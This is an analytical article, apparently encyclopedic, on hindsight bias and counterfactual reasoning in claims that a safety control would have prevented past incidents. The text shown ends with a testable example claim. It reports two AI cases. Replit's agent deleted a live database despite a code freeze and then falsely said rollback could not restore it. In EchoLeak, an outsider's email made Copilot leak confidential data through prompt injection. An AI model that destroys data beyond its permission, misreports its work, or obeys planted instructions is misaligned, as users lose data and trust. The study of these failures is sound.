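# Hindsight bias in claims that a safety control would have prevented past incidents

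## What it means to say a control would have prevented an incident

After an accident, a security breach or a software failure, people often argue for a safeguard by saying it would have prevented what happened. A *control* is any safeguard meant to stop, detect or limit harm, such as a filter, a permission rule, an alarm or an automatic brake. A *prevention claim* states that a named control would have prevented a named past incident if it had been present. Such claims tend to overstate how effective the control would have been. One reason is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely or more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Other reasons involve how people choose controls and how attackers behave, and these would remain even if everyone's judgement were perfect.

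Two incidents from the middle of 2025, both involving AI products, serve as examples throughout.

### A deleted database and a leaking assistant

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was nine days into a trial of the platform when the agent deleted his project's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and the loss was 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function could not restore the data. That was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The AI Incident Database's *Incident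 1152* dates the event to 18 July and qualifies nearly every detail with "reportedly".

The deletion was possible because Replit apps at that time used the same database for development, where builders experimented, and production, where the finished app served real users. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that such a deletion "should never be possible". He added that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in both The Stack and Tom's Hardware). According to NDTV, the same post promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so the company announced the fix before it had finished establishing the cause. Replit's blog post on the new feature was more modest. Its opening lines, which appear in PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise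 data integrations*, describe separate databases as making the work "safer".

The other incident concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read its user's emails and files and is built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending the user a crafted email, even if the user clicked on nothing in it. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, is a case of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had repaired the flaw by the time of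 the disclosure. Goldman also reported Microsoft's statement that no customer was affected.

Replit's agent destroyed real data, although nobody was attacking it. EchoLeak needed an attacker, and the only people known to have carried it out were the researchers who found it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, therefore records EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability and reserves the label of realised harm for events in which a real party suffered a consequence. Saying that a control "would have prevented" EchoLeak strictly means that the control would have stopped a demonstration.

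### What the claim asserts

A prevention claim is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened in July 2025 if Replit had already separated its databases. At best, people can observe the *recorded path*, the sequence of steps in the incident as someone later reconstructed it. The usual argument finds a step on that path that the control would have blocked and concludes that the harm would not have followed.

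The record of an incident is often too thin to support the claim that a control would have prevented it. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Some of the best-known details, including the line that the agent had "panicked", come from the agent's own answers when Lemkin questioned it afterwards. Those answers are weak evidence about why the deletion happened, because a language model generated them on request and the same agent had just given Lemkin a false account of whether the data was recoverable. The case for separate databases does not depend much on why the agent deleted the data, only on the fact that it could write to the live data. But a claim that a monitor meant to catch an agent in a confused state would have prevented the deletion would depend on the agent's answers, which are the least reliable part of the record.

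Even with a complete record, the claim that a control "would have prevented this" can be narrow or broad, depending on what "this" means. On the narrowest reading of Masad's claim, an agent working in the development environment cannot delete the production database. Separating the development and production databases ensures that almost by definition, provided that the separation is in place and the platform enforces it. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent "is not able to modify the production database". On a wider reading, a customer's live data is safe from the agent's mistakes. Separation does not guarantee this, because the same documentation explains that when the user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's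 approval, a sensible second control that is needed because separation alone does not protect the data. A user can also connect an app to some other database, to which the separation does not apply. Tom's Hardware interpreted the promise even more broadly, summarizing the company's response as sounding as if the agent could never again go so badly wrong.

A control covers only certain systems, and only from a certain date. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of Replit's announcement, describes a trial version for new apps, with existing apps to follow. Under one older arrangement, a copied app continued to share a database with its original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

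### Who makes such claims, and what rests on them

Developers make prevention claims to reassure customers, as Masad did. Customers make them too. SaaStr wrote that under the new system its data would have stayed isolated from the agent, "preventing the catastrophic deletion entirely". Security vendors use them to show why their advice is worth following. Evoke Security (2025) wrote that the Replit situation "would have been avoided" with the most basic good practice in software development. Researchers tend to word the claim more cautiously. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content "could have blocked" the attack. Accident investigators make the same kind of claim when they recommend a device after a crash, as do regulators when they count the past accidents that a proposed rule would have averted.

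Prevention claims inform expensive decisions, such as which safeguard a company builds first, which product a buyer chooses, and whether a regulator imposes a cost on a whole industry. A developer of an AI system may also include a prevention claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim can then affect whether the system goes into service.

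Overstating what a good control would have prevented does harm here because it makes the other safeguards look redundant. A customer who believes that separate databases completely rule out data loss has little reason to pay for backups and practise restoring them. Yet recovery saved Lemkin's data. Lemkin's own counterfactual, given to Fortune, was much more restrained than his company's. He said that if he had known what he had since learned about AI tools, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's statement about the data and found that it was wrong.

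### Three sources of overstatement

Anyone who judges a control after an incident already knows which of many possible failures happened. In early July 2025, a Replit customer might have worried about leaked passwords, runaway bills, faulty code or lost data, with no particular reason to worry most about lost data. SaaStr admits that its team never imagined that the preview and development databases were the same. After 18 July, it was hard to think about the product without considering that fact. This knowledge inflates a prevention claim most at the steps where a person would have had to act, because it seems obvious afterward that someone would have switched the control on or heeded its warning. For instance, The Stack chided Lemkin for believing the agent when Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function, but the guide's importance is much clearer to a reader who knows that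 the data was recoverable.

A control that people chose because of an incident will nearly always fit that incident. Suppose a team reviews twenty candidate controls after a failure, and each would independently stop one in ten failures of that kind. The chance that at least one would have stopped this failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The team adopts that control and can truthfully say that it would have prevented the incident. Its chance of stopping the next such failure is still one in ten. Separating databases is a far better control than the ones in this invented example, and software engineers had long used it before Replit adopted it. But the fact that it would have stopped the Lemkin deletion is no evidence of its quality, since Replit introduced it for that reason.

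Blocking the path an attacker took may only lead the attacker to try another. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot and got past several of Microsoft's existing defences, so one more obstacle is unlikely to have made them give up. Other routes also came to light later. The Next Web reported that another security company, Varonis, told Microsoft in August 2025 of a different way to extract data from the consumer version of Copilot, and then demonstrated a further one, SearchLeak, against the business version. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records that flaw in June 2026, and the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records yet another, which Microsoft patched in August. However, SearchLeak required the user to click on a link, which EchoLeak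 did not, so Microsoft's repairs may have made attacks harder, and nobody has shown that all of these routes were open in early 2025. Still, anyone who claims that a filter would have prevented EchoLeak, and therefore the theft of data through Copilot, has to assume that they were closed.

Of these three, only the effect of knowing the outcome is hindsight bias in the psychologist's sense. The other two would mislead even an unbiased judge. Suppose we could rerun July 2025 with separate databases, or the EchoLeak email with one more filter, and see exactly what would have happened. The deletion would fail and the email would leak nothing. Both results would be correct, but neither would measure how much protection the control gives. Each problem therefore needs its own remedy. Hiding the outcome from the judge can reduce hindsight bias. A control fitted to the incident needs a trial on incidents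 that played no part in its design. To account for an attacker who changes course, someone who knows about the control has to try to get round it.

Claims about EchoLeak are open to all three errors, while claims about the Replit deletion are open mainly to the first two because no attacker was involved. The Replit agent might still have acted differently, since a language model can respond differently to the same situation, but it would not have been trying to defeat the safeguard.

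### What incidents are good for

Incidents are still firm evidence about the safeguards that were in place. Lemkin's code freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, and SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one. A single deletion is enough to refute the belief that telling an agent to change nothing will stop it from making changes. EchoLeak likewise showed that the defences around Copilot could fail. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block this sort of attack at several points along the chain and had failed at all of them. Both conclusions are more secure than any claim about what a different control would have done, because neither involves a counterfactual.

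Incidents also reveal failures that designers did not think to test for. Kumar and colleagues found 92 events in their registry in which a system failed with no attacker involved, 87 of which involved real harm. They also found that an attacker triggers every one of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a widely known test set for AI agents. A developer who relied on that test alone could have earned a perfect score without learning anything about the kind of failure Lemkin experienced.

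Both examples resemble other incidents. The AI Incident Database links the Replit entry to a report from the same month in which a Google coding tool deleted a user's files. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed a small company's production systems and their backups during a server migration. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) places EchoLeak in a family of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks appear wherever a system combines private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Designers can act on such a pattern before the next product fails.

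How far an incident bears on a different system is a matter of judgement. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, a tool that matches past incidents to new AI products, point out that this requires working out which conditions the two cases share and which differences limit the lesson. The March 2026 case had the same outcome as the Replit deletion but happened in a largely different way. The agent was carrying out a migration on the production systems themselves, so a rule confining it to a development database would have ruled out the task altogether. Incidents are also a biased sample. Kumar and colleagues observe that controls that hold are seldom reported, so they decline to estimate from their 487 records how well any control works.

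## How knowing the outcome changes judgements about precautions

Psychologists measure hindsight bias by giving people the same account of an event with different endings or none. If people who read that a flood happened rate it as having been more likely than people who read no ending do, the ending must have changed their judgement, because the rest of the account was the same. Some of that change may be justified, since people can learn something true about the danger from an accident.

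### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff introduced this method in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The others described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence stating that a different one of these outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, with the four estimates adding up to 100 per cent.

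Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, which gave 24 comparisons between a group that read a particular ending and a group that read none. In all 24, the students who read the ending gave it a higher probability. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The largest rise came from English-speaking students who read that the British had won. They put the chance of a British victory at 57.2 per cent on average, against 33.8 per cent among those who read no ending. However, only about 2 per cent of the students who read an ending treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100 per cent.

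In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as they would have done without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed what others who had read no ending would say, and overshot by 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events on the trips were. When the same people later tried to recall their answers, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

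The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the Gurkha passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those who read no ending. Similarly, if an alarm would have sounded before an incident, anyone who knows what it was warning of will probably overestimate how noticeable it would have been.

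### How large the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who does not know it about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

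The average effect of 0.39 may be somewhat high for incident reviews, which concern real events with bad outcomes. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that used real events or case histories than in studies that used almanac questions, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. The average may also be inflated because 83 of the 95 studies were published, and journals tend to prefer positive findings.

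Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given conflicting results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment, in which participants try to disregard the ending, with 890 people. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, gives the average effect as 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not, and an exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but its title and description are so similar to those of the 2025 study that it may report the same data.

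It is not clear why the two results differ so much. The neutral subject matter cannot easily explain the Brazilian result, since neutral outcomes produced the larger effects in the meta-analysis. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that researchers have found the bias in many different experiments and real settings, although Fischhoff is not a neutral judge and the article highlights studies he especially likes. One failed replication does not outweigh the rest of this evidence that the bias exists, but it is evidence against treating the bias as a fixed quantity. The effect varies too much between tasks and groups of people for a reviewer to correct an estimate by subtracting 10.8 points or any other standard amount.

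### The bridge operator

Fischhoff's students judged how likely a war or an illness was to end in a certain way, but not whether anyone should have taken precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested that question in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with an invented case in which the city of Duluth had to decide whether to employ a drawbridge operator in winter. The river normally froze then and no boats needed to pass, but an operator could watch the weather and raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river.

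Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a recording of about half an hour while watching slides. One group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. The other participants heard a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The city had decided against an operator, and a barge and blocks of ice had lodged under the bridge during the first winter. The same six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, but never the height of the new bridge. A retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, but he could not recall a particular occasion.

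Both versions use the same test, from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the city should hire the operator if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. The judge instructed the jurors to estimate that probability from what was known when the city made its decision.

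In the committee version, 6 of 25 participants (24 per cent) chose to hire the operator. In the trial version, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) held that the city should have done so. Most of those judging afterwards therefore saw negligence in a decision not to hire that three-quarters of people had made beforehand. The gap of 33 percentage points is a rough estimate because the groups were small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 55 points.

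About half of the jurors also heard a warning. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had happened and the city had paid someone to sit in a booth all winter. Of the jurors who heard the warning, 56.0 per cent found the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of those who did not. Groups of 25 and 26 people are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but other research supports the result. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and Fischhoff's 2025 review concludes that warning people has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the more successful methods made people actually state reasons why something else might have happened.

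The comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The participants were students who decided alone, whereas a jury deliberates. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame, so the setting may explain some of the gap. However, the jurors also gave higher estimates of the yearly probability of a flood, which suggests that they saw the danger differently. These estimates are hard to interpret, because participants may have decided which side to take first and then picked a number on the matching side of the 10 per cent line. Those who favoured the operator gave an average of about 16 per cent in the committee version and 18 per cent in the trial version, and those who opposed it gave about 7 per cent in both.

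The experiment shows that knowing about a flood makes the precaution seem more worthwhile. Its most important limit for prevention claims is that it does not test whether that knowledge also makes people too confident that the precaution would have worked. The judge told the jurors as a fact that raising the bridge would have freed the barge and stopped the flood, so nobody had any reason to doubt it.

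### Expert reviewers

The evidence on specialists who review incidents for a living mostly concerns *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. People can show this bias even if their view of the probabilities stays the same. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked participants to rate medical decisions and gambles, and made clear that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, even though those the researchers asked felt that outcomes should not count.

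Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. All the anaesthetists knew that the patient had been harmed, so the study shows the effect of the severity of the outcome, separate from any effect of knowing that harm had occurred.

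General practitioners who train younger doctors show the same tendency. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a June 2023 experiment at Erasmus Medical Center in which 62 supervisors scored trainees' diagnostic decisions out of ten. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. Decisions that ended badly received 5.25 on average and those that ended well 6.26, on a scale where 5 or below meant insufficient performance. The effect may be stronger in real investigations, because reviewers have more material to search. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of doctors in acute care, suggests that reviewers of a real case may search the record for signs that confirm the bad outcome, such as an unusual heart tracing that meant little at the time.

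Estimates of preventable deaths are closer to prevention claims, because reviewers must judge what would have happened with better care. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. To examine such estimates, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had doctors review the records of 111 patients who died in seven veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 per cent of the deaths, and that 6 per cent were probably or definitely preventable. After further analysis, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived for at least three months in good health with optimal care.

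Every reviewer knew that the patient had died, so the fall from 22.7 to 0.5 per cent does not measure hindsight bias. Much of it comes from asking stricter questions. More deaths could have been prevented by better care than probably would have been, and far fewer patients would have gone on to three months of good health. Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, objected that the 0.5 per cent figure rests on about seven patients, and that an error matters even if the patient would soon have died anyway. Leape, a co-author of the Institute's report, also noted that 6 per cent is close to the 8 per cent in one of the studies behind the Institute's estimate. The objections are fair, and they make 0.5 per cent a poor basis for any national total. But the three figures show how much the estimate depends on the definition of "preventable". The same difficulty arises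 with a control that would have stopped a data leak on a given day but only delayed it by a week.

Another part of the fall comes from disagreement among reviewers. In almost every case where one of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers blamed a death on an error, most of the others who read the file did not. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, a later study in which four doctors rated each death, puts the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.14, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If experts on control systems differ as much as these doctors did, one expert's opinion that a control would have prevented an incident is weak evidence, even if that expert is unbiased.

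### When the outcome is evidence

Some of the change in judgement after learning an outcome is reasonable. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review article, that American courts are too quick to dismiss outcomes as irrelevant. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. Wittlin imagines 200 decisions, half of them good. Three-quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 follow from bad decisions, so someone who initially thought a decision was 50 per cent likely to be bad should raise that to 75 per cent after seeing it end badly.

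An outcome can also help to establish what happened earlier. In one of Wittlin's cases, a police officer shot a driver who, the officer said, had moved as if to reach for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. Most of the judges thought the absence of a weapon was irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it. The dissenters replied that it could help a jury decide how the driver had really moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin accepts that hindsight bias is real and argues that courts should weigh it against the value of the evidence.

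Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* gives two reasons why a rational person would often show what psychologists call hindsight bias. First, an outside judge rarely has all the evidence that people had at the time. Before a derailment, for example, railway staff may have seen signs of trouble that aren't in the judge's file. Second, a judge who has all the evidence may have misread it, and the outcome hints at the direction of the mistake. The first reason applies readily to software. A customer who learns that an AI agent has deleted a live database can reasonably think it somewhat more likely that the company's engineers had already seen near misses.

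Hedden concedes that people may still raise their estimates too far, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that they do. Its participants had to reproduce the answers they would have given without the ending, and the group that read no ending shows roughly what those answers would have been. False endings explain part of the error, since they would mislead even a perfect reasoner. But the groups that read the true ending also gave estimates that were too high, by about 10 points on average across the four events. They misjudged what they would have said before reading the ending, regardless of what they learned from it about the Gurkhas.

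A simple calculation shows how a flood can justify a new estimate while leaving the old one correct. Suppose that the yearly risk of a flood at a new bridge is either 2 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on how ice moves in the river. Nobody yet knows which, but the evidence favours the lower figure by odds of 80 to 20. The city's best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how probable each one is:

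0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Then the river floods in the first year. A flood is ten times as probable if the risk is 20 per cent as it is if the risk is 2 per cent, so the odds change from 80 to 20 into 80 to 200. The higher figure now has a probability of about 71 per cent, and the new estimate is:

0.286 × 2% + 0.714 × 20% ≈ 14.9%

With Kamin and Rachlinski's costs, the operator is worth hiring only if the risk is above 10 per cent. The city was therefore right not to hire one before the flood, when the estimated risk was 5.6 per cent, and would be right to hire one now that the estimate is 14.9 per cent. The higher figure is a correct estimate of future risk, but it doesn't show what the city could have known when it decided. Only information that was already available then could change the 5.6 per cent estimate. For example, that estimate was too low if the city's files contained a neglected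 survey showing that ice tended to collect at the bridge, and the flood is a good reason to look for such a survey.

In this example the flood almost triples the odds of another one, a larger change than the average doubling that Fischhoff found. The size of a shift therefore does not show whether it is biased, which depends on the question the person was answering. After July 2025, Replit had good reason to think another deletion more likely than it had thought before, but whether it should have separated its databases sooner depends on what it knew, or could easily have found out, before then. People may also raise their estimates after a flood but fail to lower them after a year without one, because nobody holds an inquiry into an uneventful year. Such a year should lower the estimate slightly, from 5.6 to about 5.1 per cent.

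Even with a correct estimate of future risk, a city still has to judge how effective an operator would be. If the risk is 14.9 per cent, a city with no operator can expect about $149,000 of flood damage a year, so an operator who costs $100,000 is worth hiring only if they would prevent at least two in three floods. The past flood is little evidence of an operator's effectiveness, because no operator was on duty when it happened.

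## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Many accident investigators object that "if only" statements describe an accident that did not happen and don't explain why people acted as they did. This objection is serious for prevention claims, since every prevention claim is an "if only" statement.

### The investigators' objection

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, argued in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) that stressing what people failed to do "explains nothing about what actually happened, or why". An investigator who works backwards from a crash finds a series of points at which the crew made the wrong choice. The crew did not know the outcome and may not have noticed that they had any choices to make. David Woods, another researcher in the field, wrote that conduct which seems irrational to outsiders who know the outcome was reasonable, given the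 demands on the people involved and the resources they had. The software engineer John Allspaw quotes Woods in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), about a trading firm whose software lost it more than $460 million in 2012. Allspaw objects that the regulator listed the rules the firm had broken, and that readers took the list for an explanation.

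In the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), Erik Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod doubt that anyone can reason reliably from an effect back to its cause. They define a cause as "the identification, after the fact, of a limited set of aspects" of a situation. In their view, most accidents happen because ordinary variations in people's work combine in an unexpected way.

Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed on the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. In a video transcribed on the Adaptive Capacity Labs website, Johan Bergström of Lund University criticises the official report on the crash. According to the report, the crew noticed that the aircraft was too low and too slow, but did not abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. The report also traces the crash to an informal practice at the airline. It concludes that without this practice, the pilot monitoring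 the approach would probably have switched off both flight directors (the instruments that guide a pilot's steering), and the automatic control of airspeed would have come back on. Bergström objects that this analyses an imaginary flight. He asks why the pilots' actions made sense to them, and answers that the aircraft seemed to be behaving as they expected.

Experimental evidence also indicates that "if only" thoughts can lead people to the wrong remedy. For *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) wrote a story about a lawnmower factory where a new product had made mowers arrive unevenly along the assembly line. A worker reached up the line for the next mower, lost his balance and knocked it onto some expensive instruments. The researchers first asked 54 undergraduates to assess two remedies, changing the workers and changing their working environment. Only 13 per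 cent rated changing the workers as better.

The researchers then asked 58 management students to complete a sentence that began "If only" and ended "this accident would not have happened", and then choose a remedy. Of the 27 students who undid the accident by changing what Paul did, 56 per cent chose a remedy aimed at the workers, compared with 13 per cent of the 23 who changed the assembly line. These students might have had a remedy in mind from the start, so in another experiment the researchers chose the subject of the sentence. Among students who had to begin with "If only the worker", 24 per cent preferred retraining to redesign, compared with 9 per cent of those who began with "If only the assembly line" and 12 per cent of those who wrote no sentence. Making students think of a remedy first had no effect on their "if only" thoughts.

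These groups had only about 20 people each, and the one significant difference was between the two groups that wrote a sentence. The experiment therefore shows that people try to fix whatever they imagine undoing, but not that thinking "if only" makes them blame workers more than they otherwise would. Many people first imagine undoing a human action. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, warn that anyone who looks for a human error after an accident will find one, and that remedies aimed at it are usually misdirected. Someone who thinks "if only Lemkin had not trusted the agent" will probably propose training for customers, while someone who thinks "if only the agent could not write to live data" will propose separate databases.

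### Why investigators still need counterfactuals

Dekker objects to using counterfactuals to explain what people did, but accepts in the same article that they may be useful in a search for countermeasures, which are the subject of a prevention claim. Allspaw is stricter and holds that people must understand how an event unfolded before they can prevent the next one. That seems right for controls that work through people. An extra warning, for example, would have helped the Asiana crew only if they had carried on because they lacked one. Understanding how the event unfolded matters much less when the control blocks an agent from writing to a database, because the block works whatever the agent's reasons for trying.

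Even explanations that avoid the words "if only" usually imply a counterfactual. If the Asiana pilots held back because the aircraft seemed to be behaving normally, they would presumably have acted sooner had it surprised them sooner. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea, in which one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), we judge this by keeping the past as it was until just before the earlier event, making the smallest change that removes that event, and working out what would follow under the laws of nature.

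Philosophers have found many difficulties with the theory. The one that matters for controls is that finding the cause of a harm is not enough to show that removing the cause would have prevented the harm. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. The first assassin's shot caused the death, but without it the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway.

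Nygard (2021) objects more bluntly, in *counterfactuals are not causality*, that a counterfactual cannot be a cause because it never happened. That is true, but in the statement "if the agent had not run the command, the data would have survived", the cause is the command, which did happen. A missing control is a harder case because it is an absence. Lewis later extended the theory to cover absences, such as a gardener's failure to water plants that then die.

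Some accident investigators use counterfactuals openly. One method, Why-Because Analysis, is associated with Peter Ladkin and published by the group RVS, which says it rests on Lewis's test. The analyst uses engineering judgement to pick out pairs of events that may be linked, then asks whether the second event would still have happened without the first. If the answer is "yes" or "it could have", the first event was not a necessary cause. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* applies the test to a Lufthansa Airbus that ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993 and hit an earth bank, killing two people. In one step, the analyst asks whether the pilot who died would have been thrown against the cockpit interior if the aircraft had not hit the bank, finds this "vanishingly unlikely", and counts it as a no. Strictly, a very unlikely event could still have happened, so even this rigorous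 method depends on a judgement of probability.

### What the claim has to fix

Ladkin's test requires that "everything else" stay "the same" (the quotation marks are in the instructions), and the Warsaw accident shows why this is hard to apply literally. The crew landed about 20 knots faster than normal because the control tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the flight manual called for extra speed in such conditions. If they had landed at normal speed, either they disregarded the manual or there was no warning because the weather was different. In different weather the runway may also have been dry, since the same weather front brought both the windshear and the rain. An investigator has to choose between these scenarios before judging whether the aircraft would have stopped in time.

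Anyone making a prevention claim faces similar choices, starting with which version and settings of the control they mean. "Separate databases" could mean the trial version Replit first offered for new apps, or the current setup, in which the user approves risky changes before they reach the live data.

The point at which the control is assumed to start also matters. Under Lewis's rule, it would start just before the agent's destructive command, leaving the nine days of Lemkin's trial unchanged. If the databases had been separate from the day Lemkin created the app, those nine days might have gone differently. For example, Lemkin might have noticed that the preview and the live app held different data. Assuming separation from the first day is closer to what a customer wants to know, but it makes the claim harder to test.

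The claim should also hold the other safeguards constant, because the value of one control depends on the rest. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and replaying the behaviour of groups of AI agents, explains that if several agents could each have done the damage, removing any one of them has almost no chance of averting it. If the agents work in sequence and each depends on the one before, removing any one may be enough. The same goes for controls. Suppose that separate databases, a compulsory approval step and a technically enforced code freeze would each have stopped the Replit deletion. Three vendors could then each truthfully claim to have the control that would have prevented it, although a customer who bought all three would have avoided only one deletion.

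The claim also has to allow for how agents and people would react to the control. When a replay under *HANSARD* removes an event, the later steps find nothing there and receive no error message. A real control often produces one, and an agent that learns it lacks permission may look for another way to do the job, whereas an agent that receives no error message may assume it has succeeded. For the Asiana report's claim about flight directors, engineers can check what happens to the airspeed control when both are off, but they can only guess whether the pilot would have switched them off. If an attacker is involved, the claim should state whether the attacker may try something else.

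Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success, because a control can block a harm, detect it, delay it or reduce it. Quicker braking at Warsaw might have stopped the aircraft on the runway, or only slowed it before it hit the bank. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a "necessary explanation" of a failure as a smallest set of elements whose removal would stop the system from failing in the same way. The system may still fail in another way, so it is better to define success by the harm than by how it happens.

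"Separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion" leaves all these choices open. A testable version might run as follows:

> Suppose that, just before the agent's first destructive command on 18 July 2025, Lemkin's app had separate development and production databases, each holding the same records, and the agent could not write to production. The agent, its instructions, the code freeze and everything Lemkin had typed up to then are unchanged. The agent receives the normal response to its command and may do anything its permissions allow. Lemkin may reply to it but does not publish the app. Twenty-four hours later, every executive and company record in the production database is still there and unaltered.

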